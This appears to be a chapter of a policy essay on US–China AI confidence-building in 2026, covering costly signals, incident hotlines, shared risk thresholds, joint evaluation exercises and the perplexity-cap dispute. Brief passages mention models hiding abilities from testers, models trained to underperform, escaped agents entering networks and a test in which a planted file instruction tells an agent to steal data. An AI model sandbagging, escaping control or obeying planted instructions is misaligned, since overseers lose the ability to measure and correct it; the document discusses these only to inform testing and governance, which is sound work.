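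A signal should change a partner's mind more when an honest state is much more likely to send it than a dishonest one. Suppose the partner thinks there is a 40% chance that the other state is honest. An honest state would make a certain gesture 90% of the time, and a dishonest one 30% of the time. Seeing the gesture should raise the partner's estimate to (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3), or about 67%. If a dishonest state were just as likely to make the gesture, the estimate would stay at 40%. An estimate of 67% would be enough for a state that needs 50% confidence to cooperate, but not for a vulnerable one that needs 75%. A second gesture of the same kind would raise the estimate to 86% if the two were independent. They seldom are, because a patient, dishonest state that has accepted the burden of one gesture will probably accept the burden of another.

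The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed starting cooperation with small concessions, which are less dangerous than large ones if the partner exploits them. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), he advised a government to announce a limited concession in advance, carry it out on schedule whether or not the rival has promised anything, and invite the rival to respond in kind. The concession should be easy for the rival to check and should leave the government able to defend itself. If the rival responds in kind, the next concession can be larger. If it doesn't, the government should make a few more small ones before stopping, because a suspicious rival may dismiss the first as a trick.

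President Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline ten days later and signed a partial test ban in August. The sequence fits Osgood's theory, but the Cuban missile crisis the previous October had frightened both governments and might have led them to the same agreements anyway. Kennedy also gave up fairly little, since the United States had recently finished a large series of tests. A gesture that gives up little may therefore start an exchange, even though it is weak evidence of intentions.

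A strong state has trouble sending convincing signals because it can make many gestures without weakening its position. If the leader in AI offers a rival a seminar on model safety, it gives up nothing it would need in a race. Delaying a model that is ready for release or letting foreign experts test it would be more persuasive, because both reduce the lead. The leader must also show that it will not reverse the gesture next month. For instance, it could deliver equipment to a weaker partner instead of granting a licence that it could later revoke.

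A weak state's restraint may look like inability. Its pledge not to train models of a certain size is not evidence of restraint if it lacks the chips to train them. It can offer openness instead, for instance by reporting an embarrassing accident before anyone else discovers it or by admitting visitors to a laboratory. But openness may reveal weaknesses that the stronger state could exploit. This is a good reason for the stronger state to move first, since it can usually survive if the weaker state does not reciprocate.

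### Five measures, from cheap to costly

The easiest step is to exchange contact points, with names, telephone numbers and an agreed language for messages. A state reveals only which office handles AI security. The benefit is also modest, but it can be important when an official finds something alarming at night and needs to know whom to call. If the office moves and nobody updates the list, the contact point stops working without anyone noticing.

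Advance notice is riskier because it reveals plans. Nuclear powers already give it despite having little trust in each other. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to tell each other before launching long-range missiles, and China gave Washington some notice of its Pacific missile test in September 2024. A government could likewise announce a large cyber exercise with AI agents, so that a rival that detects unusual traffic has an innocent explanation to consider. The notice has to be specific enough to help without revealing the methods in use. An attacker could also announce an exercise and hide a real operation inside it.

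An incident channel is a designated line for alerts about serious AI incidents. In its report on AI risks, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that major powers that deeply distrust each other could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for intentional escalation. A channel reduces this danger if the sender provides facts that the receiver can check, such as the network addresses an escaped AI agent used. Sharing these facts embarrasses the sender and may help its rival learn how the sender's systems failed.

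Governments can go further by exchanging methods for testing models. A state could explain how it measures whether a model hides its abilities from testers, without sharing its own models' results. Method and result are harder to separate in tests of dangerous skills. A good test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon has to cover the difficult steps, and a list of those steps would help someone trying to build one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggested starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal no sensitive details, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

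Joint research exposes the most, because scientists who work together for months learn things that nobody planned to share. Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues examined where the risk is tolerable in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). They reject a single answer for all safety research, noting that scientists from rival countries already collaborate on AI, and judge each area by three criteria:

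- whether the work could advance dangerous capabilities
- whether it would lead a state to share sensitive information
- whether it would give the partner an opportunity to do harm, for example through access to people or systems.

Research on verification mechanisms and the development of shared protocols may be suitable areas for states to cooperate in before they trust each other. Verification research is the study of how to check what another party is doing with its models or chips. It does little to make a model more capable, and each side has a reason to take part because it would be unlikely to accept a checking device that its rival had designed alone. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as the steps a laboratory takes after a model behaves dangerously, and states can write them without exchanging code or model weights.

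The same criteria count against some work that sounds purely protective. Methods for making a model follow instructions more reliably also make it more useful as a product and as a weapon. Even verification research would fail the criteria if the partners tested their tools on a working military data centre. Bucknall and colleagues assess only the technical risks, but a government may refuse a technically harmless project because it fears looking weak at home.

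### The United States and China in 2026

The United States and China had already held a first round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side of the Geneva talks and saw them mainly as risk management. The Chinese side saw them more as a way to stabilise relations, as climate talks had been.

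President Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson as saying that the two leaders agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments, though Lim and Kok point out that they did not formalise it at the time. Diplomats and technology officials were no longer in charge. Researchers at Fudan University noted in May that trade negotiators were now the main coordinators on AI, which they attributed to the negotiators' frequent meetings and stable channel.

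Trust between the United States and China grew little over the summer. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of malicious campaigns to copy American models through distillation, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of them. China called the accusation groundless. Nine days later Reuters reported proposals from American and Chinese security experts whose unofficial dialogue helps to inform the official one. The experts warned that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave either government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* reports that they proposed putting nuclear systems off limits, requiring human control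 over consequential cyberattacks and creating a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. Bessent announced afterwards that the AI dialogue had been set up and that the United States had proposed a notification system for incidents. The Chinese commerce ministry counted this as the first AI dialogue and placed it under the economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The trade link helps because these officials had other business that kept them meeting. However, a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the AI talks, and the trade truce that the leaders extended runs only until 10 January 2027.

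Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's readout, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi proposed that the countries continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse. Both governments then announced a dialogue and a channel for incidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) stress in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that, according to China's foreign ministry, the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

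ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both the American and Chinese texts, which differ in small ways. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese State Council "in November 2026". The American text refers to "super intelligence (SI)", the Trump administration's preferred term for advanced AI, while the Chinese text refers to AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed on the new term, but China's announcement did not adopt it. The difference may only be branding, but if officials later argue over whether an accident with a modest model belongs in the channel, one side could cite the phrase "SI incidents" to argue that it does not.

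Bessent described his hopes for the dialogue on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary had not listed these areas.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the same week Washington tightened its chip restrictions. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes several versions of the commitment from that interview. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". In another, SI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", which would allow it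 to act alone in minor ones.

The official Chinese account is vaguer. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, 2026) reports that Xi wanted both countries to prevent the security risks of AI and ensure that it is "always under human control". It does not mention military decisions or the incident channel. The military commitment therefore rests on an American official's account, though Bessent may still be right, since readouts leave things out. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the commitment would work.

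It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. The governments had announced no date by 17 November, according to EconoTimes. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, and He Lifeng attended the leaders' meeting, so the two men may have discussed AI there. But the Chinese readout does not record a round, and Bessent did not mention one in his reported remarks on CNBC.

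| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Still undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Exchange of views on the risks and benefits of SI | The same, on AI | An agreed agenda |
| Next round | By November 2026 | In November 2026 | Whether it took place |
| Incident channel | Channel for SI incidents | Channel for AI incidents | Staffing, alert threshold, duties after an alert, role of companies |
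| Human control | Humans involved in military decisions, no autonomous major actions | AI always under human control | What counts as involvement and as a major action |

The gaps in the incident channel would matter within the first hour of a crisis. If an American company's agents escaped a test and got into a Chinese hospital network, the company would probably know first, but neither government has announced a duty for companies to report such incidents to the channel. If the US government heard of the incident, an official would have to decide whether it was serious enough to report. After the alert, the Chinese government might expect an explanation or help in stopping the agents, while the US government might think its duty ended with the call. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that a government could still mistake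 a technical event for an attack without shared criteria for an alert and a common understanding of the response. Severity scales and reporting deadlines can fill some of these gaps, but somebody must have the authority to apply them.

None of the steps in 2026 was a costly signal in Kydd's sense. A government that planned to race in secret could have agreed to a dialogue, an alert line and a general promise of human control without changing its plans. The two governments agreed to these steps while publicly accusing each other, which supports Sun's claim that measures that commit governments to little need little trust to begin. Talks on AI are attractive for the same reason in the nuclear field, where formal treaties have fared badly. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to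 Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) finds that concern about AI has led to modest progress in reducing nuclear risks outside traditional arms control.

### What hotlines have and have not done

Washington and Moscow set up a teleprinter hotline in 1963, after needing hours to send, decode and translate their letters during the Cuban missile crisis. Leaders first used it in a crisis in June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, and the United States sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Soviet forces in the area could watch where the aircraft flew, so Moscow did not have to rely on Johnson's word.

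Crisis communication between China and the United States has a less encouraging record. The two countries set up a direct line between their presidents in 1998. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which Washington called an accident, and Lim and Kok write that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. President Jiang Zemin did not take President Clinton's call until a week after the bombing. American diplomats waited hours for an answer in April 2001, when a US surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter. Kurt Campbell, then a White House official, complained in 2021 that calls on the existing lines had rung for hours in empty rooms. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

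A better phone line would not have solved these problems, because Chinese leaders have sometimes withheld contact to show anger, and lower officials may not dare to talk before the leadership has settled its position. Chinese officials have also objected that crisis lines encourage more American patrols near China's coast by making them safer. A weaker state can benefit from the stronger one's fear of an accident, and a hotline takes away some of that benefit.

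An AI channel could avoid part of this difficulty. Neither country gains leverage from an escaped AI agent that both want to stop, and a working-level duty officer could receive technical facts without speaking for the leadership. The Belgrade case is still a warning, because the channel is most likely to be needed when one side has already suffered harm and suspects the other acted deliberately. Officials would need standing permission to answer in those circumstances. Messaging Beijing's trade negotiators, who helped create the dialogue, would be a poor substitute for the channel at night.

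A direct line can prevent a misunderstanding between governments that want to avoid one, but it does little to stop a government that intends harm. In 2013, the United States and Russia agreed to use their nuclear risk reduction centres, which already exchanged missile notices, for warnings about cyber incidents. The Obama administration used that link in October 2016 to warn Moscow about interference in the American election. Russia received the message but continued to deny responsibility.

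India and Pakistan are unequal rivals with very little trust between them. Their armies' heads of operations have a hotline that they use routinely, including in quiet periods. It did not prevent the fighting of May 2025, but the Pakistani commander called his Indian counterpart on 10 May and they agreed to stop firing that afternoon. Outside pressure and the losses from fighting may explain the decision better than the hotline does, but the hotline let the commanders arrange the ceasefire within hours, without having to find out whom to call.

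### Telling a working channel from a ceremonial one

Silence on a channel may mean that nothing serious has happened or that nobody dares to call. Unannounced test calls help to distinguish the two. If duty officers answer within minutes on a public holiday, find an interpreter and know which company or agency to contact next, the channel probably works. An exchange of greetings at a summit shows only that the leaders' staff prepared the line for the occasion. The title of Kelly and colleagues' paper refers to the need for "a habit of talking", and regular drills take little effort and help to form one.

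What governments report through the channel is even more revealing. Reporting a rival's mistake is easy, but a government that reports its own company's accident before the other side notices accepts embarrassment it would avoid if it used the channel only for show. The alert is therefore modest evidence that it takes the channel seriously. If alerts always arrive after the newspapers have the story, or officials use the line mainly to deliver protests, the channel adds little to public statements. Outsiders will seldom see the messages, but the two governments could publish the number of alerts and the typical reply time without revealing their contents.

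The channel should also stay open during disputes, and the United States and China will have many, since they are divided over Taiwan, chips and distillation. If one side suspends the channel to punish the other, it is treating contact as a favour, and the other side should not rely on the channel in an emergency. The next evidence may come in mid-December, when Trump and Xi expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami. It would be a good sign if they named an office on each side, set a date for the first drill and agreed on a rule for when companies must call, and a bad sign if they only announced again that a channel will exist.

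## Agreeing on common definitions, risk thresholds and tests

The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 has no alert threshold, so each government will have to decide for itself which accidents warrant a call. Settling on a threshold takes several agreements. Two governments can share a vocabulary, so that "incident" means the same to both. They can require developers to follow the same management process, such as keeping a register of risks and naming someone to review it. They can run the same evaluations and adopt the same risk thresholds, which are preset levels of capability or danger that trigger a stated safeguard or restriction. They can also require the same safeguards once a model reaches a threshold.

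Countries can agree most easily on vocabulary and management processes, but these do not make their judgements comparable. Two countries could define cyber risk identically, require identical risk registers and still reach opposite decisions about the same model. If testers in both gave the model 100 attempts to break into a simulated company network and it succeeded in 20, a country with a limit of 30 successes would release it and a country with a limit of 10 would withhold it. An auditor would find that both had followed the shared process. Even with a common limit, their test results would not be comparable if one country let the model work for an hour and the other for a week.

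Choosing a limit means deciding how much danger to accept, and tests cannot determine that. Some companies have made this choice for themselves. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, their safety frameworks specify in advance which capabilities would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical training create and use biological weapons.

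The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is the nearest thing to a shared account of the evidence. Its second edition came out in February 2026, with contributions from more than 100 experts. Over 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated members of its advisory panel, but the United States declined to back that edition. The report sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and makes no policy recommendations. It can therefore help two governments find out whether they disagree about the facts or about how much risk to accept, but it does not set a threshold for them. The United Nations now also has a scientific panel on AI.

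### How the main instruments treat one risk

Two international standards published in 2023 deal mainly with management. ISO/IEC 42001 describes a management system for organisations that develop or use AI, and auditors can certify that an organisation follows it. ISO/IEC 23894 offers guidance on managing AI risks and is not meant for certification. Both let organisations choose their own criteria for acceptable risk, as does the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. The framework's vocabulary is also open to political dispute. In July 2025 the Trump administration called for NIST to remove references to misinformation and climate change from it.

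The European Union's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing technical standards for the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. They missed their original 2025 deadline. Once the European Commission formally cites a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. A separate code of practice from July 2025 covers the most capable general-purpose models. Its chapter on safety and security names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the developer defines measurable tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached, and explains which level of risk it accepts.

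China's main document is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national cybersecurity standards committee updated in September 2025. It grades risk in five levels according to where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a more specific framework in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable danger. It calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment when a model crosses a yellow line, and for halting development or deployment when it crosses a red line. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, had signed safety commitments in December 2024 that covered testing and other good practices but set no such lines.

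The table applies these instruments to an imaginary general-purpose model that takes over a simulated company network in four out of ten attempts without human help.

| Instrument | Treatment of the model | Who sets the acceptable level |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 | A risk to record, assess and treat, with no fixed class | The organisation |
| European standards for high-risk uses | Mostly outside their scope, which covers how well a high-risk system resists attack | Legislators list the high-risk uses |
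| EU code of practice | Cyber offence, in a tier that the developer has defined | The developer, supervised by the EU's AI Office |
| NIST framework | An information-security risk, with no fixed class | The organisation |
| China's governance framework | Misuse in cyberspace, at one of five levels | Whoever applies the criteria, since they include no numerical cut-off |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Green, yellow or red zone, depending on test results | The laboratory |

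Only the last framework and the EU code use a measured cyber skill to assign a model to a class with consequences, and in both cases the developer sets the threshold. "Cybersecurity" also has two meanings across the rows. In the European high-risk standards it means protecting an AI system from attackers, while in the EU code and the Shanghai framework it refers to the risk of a model attacking others. Negotiators could therefore agree to "common cybersecurity standards" but expect different things.

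A yellow zone in Shanghai is equivalent to a European tier only if the same models fall into both. Two governments could check this by classifying the same ten released models separately and comparing the results. If they agreed on eight, they could examine the other two to find out whether the tests or the thresholds caused the disagreement. This would be fairly safe because neither side would have to show the other anything unreleased.

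### What joint tests have found

Government AI institutes have tried running tests together. Their network began in November 2024 with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and China is not a member.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as it was then called, ran the first exercise in November 2024 as a pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model. Members tested the model's general knowledge, its faithfulness to a supplied text and its performance in several languages, using two software platforms, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect. They documented their methods in enough detail to discuss how differences in method had affected the results.

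Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise, reported in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). It tested two open-weight models with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to bypass the models' safeguards. The safeguards' effectiveness varied by language and type of harm. The AI models that graded the answers also varied in reliability, so a difference between two languages could come from the grader as well as from the model being tested.

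The third exercise, which the network published in July 2025, tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two strands. Singapore led one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the other on cyberattacks. The datasets for the first strand contain 158 tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks. Institutes translated them from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Two unnamed models, a larger one with closed weights and a smaller one with open weights, attempted the tasks using simulated tools that could not move real money. Two other models judged what the agents had done, and human annotators then gave their own verdicts.

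Seah and colleagues give the methods priority over the scores, and their scoring rules show how two honest institutes could disagree. In one type of task, an agent reads a file that contains a hidden instruction to steal data. An agent that refuses the whole task, including the harmless part, fails the test. An agent with a 40% failure rate may therefore have done harm less than 40% of the time, and a country that counted refusal as safe would report a lower rate.

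Technical faults also make scores ambiguous. The pass rate is the number of passes divided by the total number of tasks, including those that nobody could judge because something broke. If an agent passes 60 tasks, fails 30 and has ten that broke, its pass rate is 60%. Excluding the broken tasks would raise it to 67%, so the same agent could fall above or below a 65% threshold depending on how the rate is calculated. The cybersecurity strand has separate appendices on prompt wording and on bugs in the test computers, both of which can change a score even if the model stays the same.

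The judge models were another source of error. The developer of one claimed support only for English, yet the model had to assess tasks in nine languages. Seah and colleagues measured how often each judge disagreed with human annotators about whether an agent had passed. But the annotators could see the judges' verdicts and may have been influenced by them, which would make the measured disagreement too low. A better check would have some annotators work without seeing the verdicts.

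Two laboratories using identical methods can get different results by chance. If a model succeeds at 25% of all tasks of a certain kind, and each laboratory tests it on a different random sample of 40, the standard error of each result is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 40), or about seven percentage points. One laboratory could easily measure 18% and the other 32%. With 400 tasks, the standard error falls to about two points. An agreement on a threshold should therefore specify the number of tasks and what happens when a result is too close to the threshold to be conclusive.

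In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It recommends scoring every model's answers in the same way, but lets evaluators vary the prompts when they want to know the most a model can do. This makes sense when testing for dangerous skills, since a prompt that suits one model may hide another's abilities. The guidance does not cover agents, tests of safeguards, studies of whether a model helps people to do harm, or the interpretation of results. Members plan guidance on agents next, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

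UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records agreement that evaluators should state their aims, make their tests repeatable and report uncertainty. Members had not settled whether each evaluation needs a risk model, which is a theory of how the measured skill could lead to real harm. Without one, governments have little basis for deciding whether a score becomes dangerous at 20% or at 60%.

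Cooperation on tests has also advanced furthest among states that are not each other's main rivals. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, does not list the United States as a participant in either the language exercise or the exercise on agents. The joint tests are good evidence that friendly institutes can find errors in each other's methods, but much weaker evidence that the United States and China could do the same.

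### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026, two American companies disagreed about what a risk threshold should be based on. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity is a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers usually measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text.

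When a model predicts the next token, its loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The average over a long text is the model's pretraining loss, and perplexity is *e* raised to that average. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were guessing between two equally likely tokens. A lower loss or perplexity means better prediction. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that OpenAI's published losses start at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and drop below 0.8 for the latest models. Using natural logarithms, these losses correspond to perplexities of roughly 2.7 and 2.2.

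Pachocki wants developers to promise not to cross "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" until they understand their models better and have better tools to monitor them. Stanciuc notes that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be. The proposal is attractive because perplexity changes smoothly as models improve, developers know it before they teach a model to carry out complex tasks, and measuring it requires no list of dangerous questions. Tests of particular skills are meanwhile becoming less informative. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the evaluation organisation METR, warns that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

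Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but argues that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. In his view, loss misses much of what makes a model capable because it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good results on tasks such as writing code, and it is also easy to game.

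Kaplan's figures support the first objection. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a loss between 0.902 and 0.904, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. A column on the Chinese site Sina Finance (2026) highlights GPT-4.5, which has a lower loss of 0.876 but scores only 137. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

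A cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress, if a result from open-weight models carries over to closed ones. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* examined 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on a capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall, or 52% as fast (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The true effect of a cap might be smaller, since developers would put more effort into the later stages of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), Kaplan also makes this point and warns that the shift to reinforcement learning may be more dangerous.

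Gaming the measure could be simple. Ivanov points out that a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could be as capable as any other. A subtler method would also work. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.70 and predicts 3% of the tokens in the test text almost perfectly. If its developer made it assign those tokens a probability of one in 10,000, the average loss would rise by 0.03 × ln 10,000, or about 0.28. The model would then score 0.98, close to GPT-3.5, but might lose little ability. An examiner could detect this from the loss for each token, but not from a published average.

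The numbers are also hard to compare between companies. The Rupture Brief, citing Kaplan's post, reports that each company measures loss on its own private code. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) identifies two problems, one of which is that models divide text into tokens differently. For example, one model might split a 1,000-byte file into 250 tokens with an average loss of 1.0, for a total loss of 250. Another might split it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 1.2, for a total of 240. The second model looks worse per token but predicts the file better, because its total loss is lower.

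Rival states could deal with some of this by measuring loss per byte on a text that neither had seen before the test, with each supplying half. A developer that somehow trained on the text would get a lower loss and look more capable, which it would not want under a cap. Companies normally want high scores on AI tests, but a developer near a limit wants to look weak, so testers have to look for hidden ability.

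Other threshold measures have similar faults. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

| Measure | When a developer knows it | What it misses | How a developer could look weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training begins | More efficient methods | Count some of the training as other work |
| Perplexity | During pretraining | Gains from later training and from tools | Make the model predict unimportant text badly |
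| Capability tests | After training | Skills that nobody tested | Withhold the best prompts and tools, or train the model to underperform |

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also suggests tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its compute. Tracking compute use this way requires a definition of capability research that companies cannot evade by relabelling their work. Westover and Sheffield (2026) offer one in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* They would rather count some harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI, and they want a rule simple enough for reasonable experts to apply consistently.

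Governments could use compute or perplexity to identify early which models deserve close examination, then use capability tests to decide whether to restrict them. A model that passed the tests would not be restricted just for predicting text well, but one that learned to attack networks after pretraining could still be restricted despite a weak pretraining score. Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" allows for this, so he and Kaplan may be closer than the dispute suggests. Governments would also need a procedure for revising the limits, since capability at a fixed perplexity keeps rising.

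### Who writes the rules and who can afford to

ISO and the IEC write AI standards through a joint committee in which each participating country has one vote. But experts do most of the work in drafting groups over several years, and large companies can afford to pay for their time. Companies and consultancies supplied more than half of the members of the European committee writing standards for the AI Act, according to a January 2025 count by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. Poorer states may have a vote on the final text but no experts in the groups that draft the definitions. They may still have to follow the standard, because World Trade Organization rules generally require members to base technical regulations on relevant international standards.

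Companies also write rules for themselves. Six American ones, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord of voluntary safety commitments on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the signatories had agreed to establish standards and best practices and that perplexity could help. If those companies settle on a measure and build their systems around it, they may in effect make the choice for other countries.

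Testing is even more unequal than drafting. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, coded what each member institute did in the network's three joint exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, first annotated results and later designed tasks, but no document shows it running a model. In the exercise on agents, it wrote ten of the 158 tasks on fraud and leaks. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that these records do not prove Kenya was unable to repeat the evaluation by itself.

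Adan and colleagues distinguish control over a test's design from control over the computing power, data, money and model access it needs. In the twelve African evaluation projects they studied from 2022 to 2025, evaluators who designed the tests but did not control these resources never had more than partial independence. Institutions in richer countries can also lack control over design. The EU's AI Office helped run the cybersecurity tests in 2025, but Adan and colleagues classify its role as carrying out tests that others had designed. Unlike the evaluators who lacked resources, the AI Office could use its own to run a separate test the following year.

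A poorer state therefore needs more than extra places at meetings. It needs computing time that the provider cannot withdraw after an embarrassing result, access to a model for long enough to repeat a test, and the right to publish. It also needs a say in which harms the tests cover. Officials in Washington or Brussels might put network takeovers first, while a country where people bank by phone may care more about automated fraud in local languages.

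### Same rules, accepted tests or a short common list

States can harmonise their rules by adopting the same ones. They can choose mutual recognition, accepting another state's tests or certificates as equivalent to their own. They can also agree on a minimum common core of rules and differ on the rest.

Harmonisation works best where differences would cause danger. If one government grades its most severe incidents 1 and another grades them 5, an officer could misread an urgent alert, and neither side gains anything from keeping its own scale. The case for common risk thresholds is weaker. A country with fragile hospital networks may sensibly accept less cyber risk than one with good backups, and a single threshold would probably reflect the preferences of the most powerful state in the negotiations.

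Mutual recognition spares developers duplicate tests and lets a state without a laboratory use another's results. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) set up a useful model for chemicals in 1981. Participating countries must accept one another's safety data if the laboratory followed agreed test methods and good laboratory practice, and inspectors check the laboratories. Each country still decides whether a chemical is too dangerous to sell. Countries outside the OECD, including India, Brazil and South Africa, have joined. In an AI equivalent, states would recognise a partner's test results but keep their own thresholds. This would need more settled test methods than the institutes have today, especially for agents.

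A state needs more trust to accept a partner's final verdict on a model, because it also accepts the partner's mistakes. Aviation regulators around the world relied on the American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. After the second fatal crash, in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did, and European regulators insisted on their own review before it could fly again. In AI, a state could lower the risk by retesting a random sample of the models its partner approved. It should also keep the right to suspend recognition of the partner's approvals. Weak states have particular reason to insist on these terms, because they may have to accept the leader's certificates while the leader ignores theirs.

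Rivals are unlikely to accept each other's certificates, but they could still agree on a common core of definitions and tests. The United States and China could begin by defining a reportable incident, with a dozen worked examples, and naming one or two capabilities that both consider intolerable without strict safeguards. One plausible candidate is an AI model's ability to disable a power grid without human help. They could agree on how to test for it, and each could then run the test at home with its own questions. Neither government would know whether the other had reported its results honestly, but they could at least argue about the same result. Other states could add harms of their own, such as fraud in Kiswahili, without reopening the whole list.

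## Telling other governments about risks and incidents

Even if two governments agree on what counts as an AI incident, one of them may never hear about the incidents that affect it. The company that built the model often learns of an incident before any government does, and the country where the damage happened may be the last to find out. A disclosure rule therefore has to specify what must be reported, by whom, to which governments, how quickly and in how much detail, and who else may read the report.

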